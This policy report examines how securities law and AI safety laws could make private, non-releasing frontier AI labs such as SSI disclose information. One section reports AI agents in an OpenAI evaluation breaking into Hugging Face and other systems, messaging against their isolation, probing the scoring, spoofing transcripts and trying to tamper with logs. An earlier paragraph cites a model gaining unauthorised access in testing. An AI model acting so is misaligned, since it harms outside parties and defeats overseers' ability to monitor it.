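# Extending transparency obligations to frontier AI labs that stay private

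## Why a private lab with no product can disclose so little

Transparency obligations are legal duties to give regulators, investors or the public information that a company would otherwise keep to itself. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, owe these duties mainly under two bodies of law. Securities law makes a company publish its finances and risks when it sells shares to the public. Newer AI laws in California, New York and the European Union make developers publish safety information, mostly when they release a model. A company that neither sells shares to the public nor releases a model can train very powerful systems and tell the public almost nothing about them. Closing that gap requires choosing a legal route, defining which labs it covers, finding labs that have no reason to announce themselves, and getting information from them that outsiders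 can trust.

### The two events that trigger disclosure

A US company that wants to offer shares to the public must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The form contains audited accounts, a description of the business and a long list of risks. Once its shares trade on an exchange, the company also files annual and quarterly reports. A company that raises money only from venture funds, other companies and wealthy individuals can use exemptions from registration and remain private, with no regular public reports. Its investors may negotiate access to a good deal of information, usually under a promise of secrecy. Growing large does not by itself require the company to report publicly, but a provision called Section 12(g) does require it once enough people hold its shares.

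The other event is release, which means making a model available to third parties through an app, a paid interface or a download. The legal terms are "deploy" and "place on the market". Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. A lab that keeps the model for its own staff and systems, for example to do AI research, is using it internally and does not have to publish this report.

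US state laws and federal bills count a general-purpose model as a frontier model if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to, whatever its revenue. SB 53 puts some duties on every frontier developer, whether or not it has released a model, mainly the duty to report serious incidents. But the heavier duties, including those that cover internal use, apply only to developers that also meet a size test, and a lab that sells nothing won't meet a test based on revenue.

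### Safe Superintelligence

The clearest real case is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, launched in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Fortune, 2024). Its website describes a lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI far more capable than people. SSI promises to avoid the distraction of product cycles and to keep its safety work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". There is a serious argument for this plan, because a lab that ships nothing has no customers who might misuse its models and no launch date that might cut its testing short. But the plan also removes both events that would oblige the lab to disclose anything.

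SSI has had no trouble raising money. FutureSearch's forecast *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* lists three rounds that add up to $8 billion: $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, and $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total at $7 billion, including Nvidia's money. According to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026), the data firm PitchBook had SSI at $7 billion before Nvidia invested, which would imply about $12 billion now. The $8 billion figure is the easiest to trace because each round has a date, but the Nvidia amount comes from press reports. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, noted that neither company disclosed it. The $32 billion valuation is the last one known, and it predates the Nvidia deal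 by more than a year.

The headcount is also uncertain. FutureSearch estimates roughly 50 people and Globes more than 50, while 智东西 found 33 on LinkedIn. A reader could find these numbers in a listed company's annual report.

The announcement of the Nvidia deal is an example of what a private lab chooses to publish. The joint press release from NVIDIA (2026) described a "substantial investment" and said that SSI would increase its computing power "by an order of magnitude", but it gave no starting figure, so readers can't calculate the new total. It also said that Nvidia invested after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". Someone outside SSI has therefore seen the work and judged it worth a very large sum. Nvidia could ask for that access as a condition of investing, which the public had no way to do.

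SSI's training compute, the number most AI laws use to set their thresholds, is not public either. Outsiders cannot tell whether SSI has trained a model above 10^26 operations, and therefore whether it is a frontier developer. SSI could certainly have afforded to train one. An Nvidia H100, a standard training chip of 2024, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in a large run. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Failed runs and experiments would add to that, but even by the lowest count, from Globes, SSI had raised about $2 billion before Nvidia's investment.

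In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said that its first model was about to appear, but by early December SSI had still released no model, product or paper. Sutskever has softened the original plan somewhat, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that even going straight to superintelligence would involve gradual release. FutureSearch puts the chance that SSI publishes or announces anything in 2026 at 8%, and the chance that it shows the public nothing through the end of 2028 at 42%. These are one forecaster's judgements, made without inside information, but they mean a rule that applies only after a release could plausibly not cover SSI for years.

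Other young labs have raised comparable sums but are not in the same position. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in July 2025, according to Parameter, and later agreed with Nvidia to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems. In announcing the deal, Nvidia described platforms for "customizable AI at scale" and wider access for businesses and researchers. A lab with that plan needs outside users, so it will eventually meet the release trigger. Reflection AI, which raised $2 billion in October 2025, set out to publish its models' weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run them, which is about as complete as a release can be. Like SSI, both labs are private and have no duty to report as a listed company does, but SSI also has no near-term plan to give anyone else access to a model.

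### What a listing makes a lab reveal

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, instead went public in 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC, which the rules allow. The public version followed on 26 October. Shares began trading on 19 November and opened 34% above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

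Anthropic's S-1 filing runs to more than 300 pages. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, a net loss of $80.7 billion (of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on convertible notes), and 5,300 employees. Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue. The risk section takes up about 94 pages. In it, Anthropic disclosed that its model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing, and estimated that 5% to 7% of the year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the company has $131 billion in hand and compute commitments of roughly $800 billion.

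SSI does not have to publish comparable figures. It has no customers to list, but it does have accounts and compute contracts, and it presumably runs security tests.

Before its own filing, Anthropic too was known to outsiders mostly through other companies' disclosures. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor site's attempt to reconstruct the company's finances while the draft was still confidential, noted that a reported compute contract worth $1.25 billion a month had come to light in SpaceX's filing. Outsiders cannot count on such disclosures, even when a lab's partner is a listed company. Nvidia is listed, and it announced its SSI deal without giving the price.

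An S-1 is also written for people deciding whether to buy shares, so it covers safety problems where they could cost shareholders money and emphasizes them accordingly. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the difficulty of aligning AI systems (getting them to pursue what their developers intend) as fairly ordinary. Most of what the public knew about the safety of Claude models before October 2026 came from reports that Anthropic published alongside its releases. SSI has produced neither an S-1 nor reports of that kind.

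### Why outsiders care about models nobody has released

An unreleased model may still be a public concern, even though nobody outside the lab can use or misuse it. A lab may well put its best model to work internally first, above all on AI research. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", using AI to build better AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and Anthropic argues that it would lose to its rivals without doing this. If that is right, the most consequential use of a model could happen before any release, or without one, and a disclosure duty tied to release would come too late.

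The other problem is that an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, can affect outsiders even when only its developer is using it. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation of its models' hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

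The agents got into Hugging Face's live systems and, according to Dubach (2026), reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database, computing clusters and some code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in the software it had shipped to users, though Dubach cautions that this does not show the agents were unable to make any. OpenAI said that one of the models involved was an internal prototype. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents had also entered the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud provider, and an account on another service that OpenAI did not name. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Outsiders learned of that alert two months later, from OpenAI's technical account.

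METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to the first reports, including The Decoder's summary of OpenAI's account, the agents were stealing solutions to the test. METR concluded that they had mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. It took people from outside the company to make that correction, which matters to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. Some of the evidence was unreliable, since 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, and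 Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents had tried to tamper with logs.

One incident at OpenAI, a very large lab with many products, is not evidence that anything similar has happened at SSI. But the harm came from testing, and a lab with no product still has to test its models. It was also easier for the public to learn about this case because the victim was another technology company with its own records and OpenAI was already under constant scrutiny. When an agent misbehaves entirely inside a lab's own systems, there is no outside victim to raise the alarm. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies and wants the most serious ones investigated independently.

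### The example lab

SSI's figures are too uncertain to test a legal draft against, because the result would often depend on a number that SSI keeps private. A fictional lab can be used instead. It resembles SSI in its funding, its staff and how little it discloses, and it has invented figures where SSI's are private.

| | Example lab (fictional) | SSI, as far as the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $8 billion | $7 billion to about $12 billion, depending on the source |
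| Spending on AI over three years | $1.5 billion | Not public |
| Staff | 50 | About 50 |
| Revenue | None | None |
| Models above 10^26 operations | One | Not public |
| Releases | None | None |

The example lab has sold its shares only in private deals and uses its one large model only internally, so neither trigger has occurred. The model still makes it a frontier developer. Whether it is also a large frontier developer depends on which law's size test applies, since some are based on what a lab earns and others on what it spends.

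## How securities law decides which companies must report

The example lab has raised $8 billion and has never filed a public report. Under US securities law, it could probably continue this way for years, because the duty to report depends on how a company sells its shares and how many holders it has, not on how much it raises. A company must report if it sells shares in an offering registered with the SEC, lists them on a stock exchange, or has enough holders to exceed the limits in Section 12(g). The company chooses whether to register an offering or list its shares, but Section 12(g) applies regardless, so it is the provision that could require a lab to report even if it wants to stay private.

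### Offerings, listings and the count of holders

A company begins a registered offering by filing an S-1. Jia explains in *The LLM Public Offering* that the company must disclose anything a reasonable investor would think important in deciding whether to buy, and that no SEC disclosure requirement specifically addresses modern AI risks. When Anthropic described the dangers of its models in its S-1, it was therefore applying this general test rather than answering a list of safety questions. A company can stop filing the regular reports that follow an offering if it has fewer than 300 holders of record at the start of a later financial year and no other ground for reporting.

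A company that lists on an exchange registers its shares under a separate provision, Section 12(b) (Securities Law Blog, *Section 12g Registration*, 2021). Most companies, including Anthropic, list at the same time as their offering. But Slack, which makes office messaging software, still took on the reporting duty when it listed in 2019 without selling new shares.

Section 12(g) dates from 1964. According to the SEC, it now requires a company other than a bank to register a class of shares if the company has more than $10 million in total assets and the class has either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors. Individuals usually qualify as accredited by having a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home, or an income above $200,000 in each of the last two years. Under the SEC's final rule on the thresholds, the company counts its holders on the last day of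 its financial year and then has 120 days to register.

A company can register under Section 12(g) without selling shares. It files a Form 10, which contains much the same information as an S-1, and then files regular reports. Registration therefore provides most of the transparency that an initial public offering would.

Shares that staff receive through a compensation plan usually don't count toward the limit, so a company with thousands of employees can pay them all in stock without coming closer to it. Congress added this exclusion in the JOBS Act of 2012, which was meant to make it easier for young companies to raise money. The act also raised the main limit, which had been 500 holders of record, accredited or not, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

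The old limit of 500 shareholders influenced large companies. Facebook said in January 2011 that it expected to pass the limit that year and would therefore begin publishing financial reports by the end of April 2012. It filed for a public offering in February 2012, two months before the JOBS Act became law. The Act's higher limit would have given Facebook much more time before it had to report.

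In October 2012, SEC staff estimated that about 87% of the companies then reporting because of Section 12(g) would not have had to report under the higher limit, according to Widener Law's summary of their study. The staff also cited research in favour of the change, on the grounds that private companies avoid revealing information to competitors and appear to invest with a longer view than listed ones. SSI makes a similar case when it promises to keep its safety work away from short-term commercial pressure. The argument may have merit for investors, but it does not address the interests of people who own no shares and might still want to know what a company is building.

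### Raising billions under Regulation D

Large private companies that sell shares without registering the sale mostly use Rule 506 of the SEC's Regulation D, which does not limit the amount raised. Under Rule 506(b), a company can sell to any number of accredited investors and up to 35 others who can judge the risks, provided it does not advertise. Rule 506(c) allows advertising, but every buyer must be accredited and the company must take reasonable steps to verify this.

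A lab that raises money from venture funds, sovereign wealth funds and chipmakers easily meets these terms. Companies and investment funds made more than 34,000 offerings under Regulation D in 2025 and raised nearly $2.4 trillion, up from nearly 14,000 offerings and $588 billion in 2009.

The public gets a short notice called Form D, which the company files within 15 days of the first sale and the SEC puts online. It lists the company's name, address and state of incorporation, its directors and executive officers, the exemption it is using, the size of the offering, the amount sold so far and the number of investors. The company can tick a range for its revenue or decline to disclose it. The notice does not include financial statements, a valuation or a list of investors. The company does not have to explain what the money is for, except to state how much will go to its officers and directors.

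If the example lab filed a Form D for each funding round, a reader could add up the $8 billion it had raised and see who ran the company. But the form might list the lab's industry only as "Other Technology", and the reader could not tell that the lab had spent $1.5 billion on AI or trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

A missing Form D proves little, because a company that files late or not at all does not automatically lose its exemption. A company can also rely directly on Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act, the general exemption for private sales, which requires no notice.

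### Holders of record and the people behind them

Whether a company must report under Section 12(g) depends in part on who counts as a holder of its shares. Under SEC Rule 12g5-1 (eCFR, *Definition of securities “held of record”*), a holder of record is a person or entity listed as an owner in the company's own register. A corporation, partnership, trust or other organisation counts as one holder, however many people have money in it. The holder of record may not be the beneficial owner, broadly the person who gains or loses with the value of the shares.

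PwC's *How is the number of record holders determined under Rule 12g5-1?* explains that a broker holding shares for clients in ordinary brokerage accounts also counts as a single holder, and that the SEC first proposed counting the clients but then adopted a rule that does not.

A special purpose vehicle (SPV) is a partnership or limited liability company that pools many investors' money to buy one company's shares. The investors own interests in the SPV, and the company's register lists the SPV as a single shareholder. Suppose that 30 funds hold shares in the example lab directly, 40 SPVs with 250 investors each hold the rest of the outside investment, and all of these shares are of one class.

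| | Holders in the register | Holders if each SPV investor counts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 funds holding directly | 30 | 30 |
| 40 SPVs with 250 investors each | 40 | 10,000 |
| 50 staff paid in shares | Excluded | Excluded |
| **Total** | **70** | **10,030** |
| Section 12(g) limit | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Under the legal counting method, the lab is 1,930 holders short of the 2,000 limit. If the investors behind the SPVs counted, the lab would have five times as many holders as the limit, and an average of 50 investors per SPV would be enough to pass 2,000. Even the larger total counts each of the 30 funds as one holder, although funds invest on behalf of their own partners.

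Platt (2022), in *Legal Guardrails for a Unicorn Crackdown*, concludes that the limit of 2,000 holders of record does not really constrain companies, since one holder of record can represent hundreds or thousands of people. Platt also thinks Congress knowingly chose to count holders of record. Other provisions of the same statute refer to beneficial owners, and during the JOBS Act debate, Democrats tried and failed at least four times to let the SEC count beneficial owners under Section 12(g).

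*Silicon Valley Faces a Reckoning Over Special Purpose Vehicles*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Case Western Reserve law professor Anat Alon-Beck, describes how special purpose vehicles (SPVs) brought billions of dollars into AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Thousands of people invested this way, but the share register listed far fewer names. On 11 May 2026, OpenAI announced that unauthorised transfers of its shares through SPVs, digital tokens and similar arrangements might be invalid, and Anthropic declared transactions without its board's approval void. Alon-Beck interprets the announcements as a clean-up before a public offering by companies that had long profited from the arrangement. She may be right, but the announcements concerned unauthorised deals, so they are weak evidence that either company set out to evade the shareholder count. They do suggest that the registered names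 had come to represent investors whom the companies had never approved.

SPVs only partly explain how a lab can grow so large in private. The 30 funds could supply the entire $8 billion themselves, at an average of $267 million each, with no SPVs to look through. SSI added one holder when it took a reported $5 billion from Nvidia. Section 12(g) is based on how widely a company's shares are held, which was a reasonable proxy for public interest when a company needed many investors to become large, but frontier labs don't need many.

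### The rule against evasion

Under Rule 12g5-1, beneficial owners count as holders of record if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the form of holding is used primarily to circumvent Section 12(g). The SEC would have to prove both that purpose and that the company knew or had reason to know of it. It is hard to prove that circumvention is the primary purpose of a special purpose vehicle (SPV), because SPVs also have an ordinary commercial use. Investors with $20,000 each cannot buy into a funding round with a $10 million minimum, but an SPV lets them pool their money and spares the company from dealing with them one by one.

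The SEC and private plaintiffs have rarely invoked this clause, and courts have left little precedent on what it means. In the JOBS Act, Congress told the SEC to examine whether it needed stronger tools to enforce the clause. Holland & Knight's *JOBS Act Section 504 Report on Authority to Enforce Exchange Act Rule* (2012) explains that SPVs were the main worry because each vehicle might count as a single investor. The SEC staff found their existing powers adequate and recommended no legislation. Part of their reasoning was that companies would have less motive to evade a limit of 2,000, but they wrote six months after the act passed and acknowledged that the effect would take time to assess.

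The staff also conceded that evasion is difficult to detect at the outset. They were confident because they would have wide powers to gather facts once something had alerted them. The lower limit for investors who are not accredited has the same weakness, because an SPV's name in the register does not show who its investors are.

If independent brokers had created the example lab's 40 SPVs to meet demand from their clients, each SPV would probably still count as one holder. An email in which the lab's finance chief asked for SPVs in order to stay below 2,000 holders would be strong evidence of evasion, and the count could then rise from 70 to 10,030. But someone would have to find that email inside a company that files no reports. In 2021 and 2022 the SEC considered counting the investors behind SPVs whatever the SPVs' purpose, but it never issued a proposal, and Platt doubts that it could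 make that change without Congress.

### Fraud law and investors' contracts

Securities fraud law applies to private companies too. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits false statements of important facts, and misleading half-truths, in connection with the purchase or sale of any security, including shares sold in a private round under Regulation D.

Theranos, a blood-testing start-up, is the best-known private company to have faced a case under this rule. It raised more than $700 million, mostly between late 2013 and 2015. In March 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, its founder Elizabeth Holmes and its former president Ramesh Balwani with fraud. According to the SEC, they had claimed that the company would bring in more than $100 million in revenue in 2014, but it brought in little more than $100,000. They also claimed that its portable analyser could run a comprehensive range of tests on a few drops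 of blood, but the company ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. Theranos and Holmes settled without admitting or denying the charges. In a separate criminal case, a jury convicted Holmes in January 2022 of defrauding investors, and the judge later sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

So fraud law can reach a private company, and the penalties are severe, but in the case of Theranos it was enforced too late to warn anyone. The Wall Street Journal exposed the problems in October 2015, with the help of former employees, when Theranos was 12 years old and already selling tests to patients. The SEC brought charges more than two years later. The jury that convicted Holmes of defrauding investors acquitted her on the charges about patients. Federal regulators of clinical laboratories acted sooner than the SEC. In July 2016, after inspecting the company's California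 laboratory, they moved to revoke its certificate and to bar Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years. Their power came from a law about laboratories, which applied no matter who owned the company's shares.

A frontier lab could obey Rule 10b-5 and still publish nothing. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the rule's ban on misleading statements. A lab that tells its investors nothing about a dangerous test result may therefore comply, unless the omission makes something else it said misleading. Only people who bought or sold the securities can bring private lawsuits under the rule. If the example lab's agents broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the victim could not sue under this rule over the lab's failure to warn it.

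Investors who want more than honest answers negotiate for it, and in a large funding round the main investors usually obtain information rights. These typically entitle them to annual and quarterly accounts, a budget, and meetings with management. Some also get a board seat or the right to send an observer. They promise to keep what they learn secret, and they have their own reasons to do so. For example, an investor who publicised a model's dangerous behaviour in testing would damage the value of its own stake. Nvidia's access to SSI's research before it invested probably went well beyond the standard terms.

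People who invest through an SPV usually know less about the company than the funds do. The SPV is the shareholder, so any information rights belong to it, and its investors depend on what its manager can get and is allowed to share. Of the example lab's 10,030 investors, the 30 funds might be the only ones to see its accounts.

Rule 701 gives employees a limited right to information. A private company that sells more than $10 million of shares or options to its staff in 12 months must give the recipients financial statements and a description of the risks. A lab that pays 50 sought-after researchers largely in stock could well pass that figure. It could require those employees to keep the information confidential, and it would still not have to give any to outsiders.

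### What the SEC changed and proposed in 2025 and 2026

Recent SEC policy has made it easier for companies to raise money privately. In March 2025, SEC staff agreed that a company advertising a Rule 506(c) offering could generally verify that an individual is an accredited investor by requiring a minimum investment of $200,000 and written assurances from the investor. Before that, companies often asked for tax returns or bank statements, which discouraged many of them from using Rule 506(c).

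The SEC's regulatory agenda of 14 May (SEC, 2026) listed two further plans for private markets. One, "Updating the Exempt Offering Pathways", would simplify how private businesses raise capital and change the standards for accredited investors, according to BCLP's *SEC 2026 Regulatory Agenda Continues Focus on Easing Disclosure Requirements* (2026). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses SEC’s 2026 Rulemaking Agenda* (2026) gives October 2026 as the planned date for that proposal, though dates on these agendas are targets and often slip. The other plan would widen Rule 144, which lets holders of privately sold shares resell them without registration. Easier resale could spread a lab's shares among more holders and bring it closer to the limit. But a private company can restrict transfers, and Anthropic tried to enforce such restrictions with its declaration in May 2026.

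On 30 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed changes to its investment fund rules that would give ordinary investors more access to private markets. It also asked for comment on letting people qualify as accredited investors by passing an exam or holding a professional credential, such as a public accountant's licence.

The SEC has proposed lighter duties for companies that already report, in the hope that more companies will then choose to list. Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* describes a May 2026 proposal that would let reporting companies replace their quarterly reports with a single half-year report. Another proposal would allow more than 80% of public companies to disclose less because of their size. Critics reply that companies stay private because private capital is plentiful. SSI is evidence for their view, since it has raised billions without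 needing public investors.

Rule 12g5-1, which sets out how holders are counted, lists no amendment after January 2021 in the eCFR text current to August 2026. But a broader definition of "accredited investor" would loosen Section 12(g) without any change to that rule. Anyone who qualified through an exam or a licence would no longer count towards the limit of 500 non-accredited investors, so the example lab could take on more small investors directly and still have no duty to report.

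## Whether to extend securities reporting or write a separate safety duty

A drafter who wants to cover the example lab can either change securities law so that very large private companies report as listed ones do, or write a separate model safety duty. Securities reporting already has forms, auditors and an experienced regulator. Officials and scholars have debated for more than a decade whether it should cover more private companies, mostly without AI in mind.

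### The case for making large private companies report

Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, made the best-known case for reform in an October 2021 speech called "Going Dark", which Cooley PubCo's *SEC Commissioners Speak* (2021) describes. Lee said the estimated number of unicorns, private start-ups worth at least $1 billion, had risen from 39 in 2013 to 900. Congress had twice before found important parts of the economy opaque and responded by requiring reports, from listed companies in the 1930s and from widely held unlisted ones in 1964. Lee wanted the SEC to reconsider who counts as a holder of record, so that the count would be closer to the real number of investors.

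Jennifer Fan's *Regulating Unicorns* (2016) argued that unicorns should disclose more than the law requires. Elizabeth Pollman's *Private Company Lies* (2020) argued that fraud at such companies hurts employees and other outsiders as well as wealthy investors, and called for more public enforcement. More enforcement would make a lab's statements more reliable but would not require it to make any. Alon-Beck and Livingstone's *Mythical Unicorns and How to Find Them* found that the average number of shareholders of record at unicorns going public doubled in the ten years after the JOBS Act. Under the pre-Act limit of 500, the average unicorn would have had to report before its offering.

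Langevoort and Thompson (2013), in *“Publicness” in Contemporary Securities Regulation After the JOBS Act*, offer a justification that does not depend on investors. Narrowly, "publicness" means the rules that securities law puts on companies it treats as public. More broadly, it means the transparency, accountability and openness that society demands of powerful institutions before it accepts their power as legitimate. Langevoort and Thompson argue that this broader demand has shaped the rules more than people generally admit. In 2010, for example, Congress made reporting companies disclose their use of "conflict minerals", whose sale can fund armed groups, though few investors needed that information to value a share. If this account is right, a company can owe the public information because of what it might do to other people, even if it has few shareholders.

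Several proposals would replace or supplement the count of holders in the register:

- Langevoort and Thompson would look at how much a company's shares trade. They would also reserve the fullest duties for companies worth more than $700 million.
- Guttentag, in *Patching a Hole in the JOBS Act*, would exempt companies worth less than $35 million or with fewer than 100 beneficial shareholders. Other companies could either report or adopt a substitute, such as severely restricting trade in their shares.
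- Senator Jack Reed's bill of September 2022 would have covered private companies worth more than $700 million, not counting shares held by affiliates, and companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least 5,000 employees. These figures come from Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Senators Introduce Legislation Requiring Large Private Entities to Register with the SEC* (2022).
- Christian Leuz, an accounting professor at the University of Chicago, suggests in Chicago Booth Review's *Is the US Economy ‘Going Dark’?* that companies with more than 500 or 1,000 staff should disclose some information, in return for the benefit of limited liability.
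- Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, would count the investors behind SPVs and make a company report once it had raised, for example, $1 billion under Regulation D or had 250 shareholders.

### Which proposals would reach the example lab

Lee did not specify a new way of counting, so the table assumes that the SEC would count every investor behind an SPV. It also assumes that the lab raised its $8 billion under Regulation D.

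| Proposal | Test | Would the example lab report? |
|---|---|---|
| Lee | 2,000 holders, including SPV investors | Yes, with 10,030 |
| Langevoort and Thompson | Trading volume | No, its shares barely trade |
| Guttentag | $35 million in value and 100 beneficial holders | Yes, unless it restricts trading |
| Reed | $700 million in value, or revenue and staff | Yes, on value |
| Leuz | 500 or 1,000 staff | No, it has 50 |
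| Strauss and colleagues | $1 billion raised or 250 shareholders | Yes, on both |

Counting investors would not work if the 30 funds had supplied all the money, because the lab would then have only 80 holders, including its staff. That is too few for either Lee's approach or Guttentag's. Guttentag's alternative is to restrict trade in the lab's shares, which a secretive lab would probably be happy to accept.

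Tests based on value or money raised are harder to avoid. If the lab is worth at least the $8 billion it has raised, its affiliates (broadly, the people and companies that control it) would have to own more than 91% of it for the remaining shares to be worth less than Reed's $700 million threshold. But Reed's bill would have given a company 18 months to register after the end of the first financial year in which it passed the threshold, according to Flook's *Senate Bill Would Force Large Private Companies to Register with SEC*. A lab that passed it in September 2024, with a financial year ending in December, could have waited until the end of June 2026. By then, it could have trained a frontier model and used it internally for months.

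A lab could avoid the cap that Strauss and colleagues propose by selling shares under a different exemption. The example lab could sell $5 billion of shares to one chipmaker under the general exemption in Section 4(a)(2), and a cap limited to Regulation D would not count that sale. A drafter could fix this by making the cap count all unregistered sales.

### The case against

The SEC's current leaders see the growth of private markets mainly as a success. Atkins (2026), in *Opening Remarks At Private Markets Roundtable*, praised these markets for giving businesses the money to experiment, grow and often mature before taking on the obligations of a public offering. Uyeda (2025), in *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda at the SIFMA’s Private Markets Valuation Roundtable*, credited private capital with supporting jobs and innovation. A duty based on money raised would fall on some companies while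 they are still finding out whether their research works, the period these commissioners want to protect.

That argument is persuasive for a small company that struggles to raise money, but much less so for a lab with $8 billion. In *Remarks by Commissioner Crenshaw at Symposium on Private Firms*, Crenshaw (2022) observed that much of the private capital seemed to be going to companies that stayed private longer and raised more and larger rounds. The public also can't count on such companies to list eventually. In *Remarks by Commissioner Peirce on Private Secondaries in Capital Markets*, Peirce (2026) acknowledged that new ways for private investors to sell their stakes reduce the pressure on companies to go public.

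SSI's argument that commercial pressure would distort its work has some support. Chicago Booth Review describes research suggesting that quarterly reporting pushes managers towards projects with quick returns. But a company can report without listing its shares, and so have no daily share price to defend. Reporting annually would also remove most of the quarterly pressure.

Critics have a stronger argument when they ask whom the reports would protect. Steve Kaplan, a finance professor at Chicago who invests in private equity funds, told Chicago Booth Review that he could not see what systemic problem more disclosure by private companies would address. A fund that puts $267 million into a lab can hire experts and refuse to invest until it gets answers. The Heritage Foundation (2017) adds that companies selling shares privately already tell buyers a good deal, even without mandatory disclosure.

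Luigi Zingales, also at Chicago, replies that even university endowments and pension funds can misallocate their money when private funds do not report in a standard way. Langevoort and Thompson cite a finding that the vast majority of smaller companies that stopped reporting to the SEC then disclosed nothing to their shareholders. Those shareholders had little bargaining power, though, so the finding is weak evidence about Nvidia's position when it invested in SSI.

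I would put more weight on people who have no investment to protect.

People whose servers a lab's agents might attack have no bargaining power to make the lab disclose information, and the information it gives investment funds stays confidential. Extending securities reporting for their benefit would change the purpose of the reports, though, and a form written for investors may not include the information outsiders need.

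### Evidence from Europe

The US is unusual in letting most large private companies keep their accounts secret. Chicago Booth Review explains that most private limited companies in the EU must publish audited annual accounts, although member states can exempt smaller ones. UK limited companies file accounts with Companies House, whose register anyone can search. Larger companies in both places also describe the main risks they face, and the UK's biggest private companies must explain how they govern themselves.

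A British version of the example lab would have to file accounts, but the law would treat it as a small company. A UK company generally qualifies as small if it meets two of three conditions: turnover of no more than £15 million, assets of no more than £7.5 million, and an average of no more than 50 staff. The lab has billions in assets, but it qualifies because it has no turnover and exactly 50 staff. It could normally file a balance sheet with notes, keep its profit and loss account private and skip the audit. The EU's rules have the same structure with different amounts. If the lab hired one more person and stayed above 50, it would eventually count as medium-sized and have to file audited accounts and a description of its main risks. Even the small-company balance sheet would show roughly how much money the lab had left, which a Form D does not.

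Researchers have also used Europe's varying exemptions to estimate how compulsory reporting affects innovation. Matthias Breuer, Leuz and Steven Vanhaverbeke, whose study Chicago Booth Review summarises, used data from 26 European countries between 2000 and 2014 to compare places where the rules covered more companies with places where they covered fewer. They also used Germany's delay in enforcing the EU's accounting rules until 2007. Where more companies had to report, fewer had research staff or introduced new products and processes. They estimate that raising the share of companies that must report by 10 percentage points would reduce the share of innovating companies by 3% relative to the European average.

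In a separate study with a similar design, Breuer estimated that making another 10% of an industry's companies publish full accounts would raise the rate at which new companies enter the market by 6% relative to the EU average. Customers, suppliers and competitors gained from the information, but the extra competition did not seem to improve how industries used their resources overall.

These studies cover ordinary companies whose accounts can show rivals where the profits are. The example lab has no profits to reveal, though its spending on chips might interest competitors. A rule for a handful of frontier labs would barely change the share of companies that report. The innovation result is therefore a better argument for keeping a rule narrow than for having none. Companies may also accept disclosure more readily when their rivals face it too. Michael Minnis and Nemit Shroff surveyed more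 than 2,000 European companies and 25 accounting standard setters, and a slight majority supported the EU's rules. Companies disliked publishing their own figures but valued seeing those of other companies.

None of this work measures what happens when companies publish safety information. A study of US mining by Hans Christensen and three colleagues comes closer. It found that when the US required listed mining companies to disclose safety breaches, mutual funds became more likely to sell shares in companies that had been cited. Investors can apply that kind of pressure only if they can sell easily, and the example lab's investors cannot.

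### Whether a securities filing would cover catastrophic risk

Ann Lipton, a law professor, argued in *Not Everything Is About Investors* (2020) that corporate filings have long served employees, competitors, local communities and others who own no shares. When large companies stay private, these readers lose information that the law was never designed to give them. Lipton proposes designing disclosure explicitly for them instead of relying on documents written for investors.

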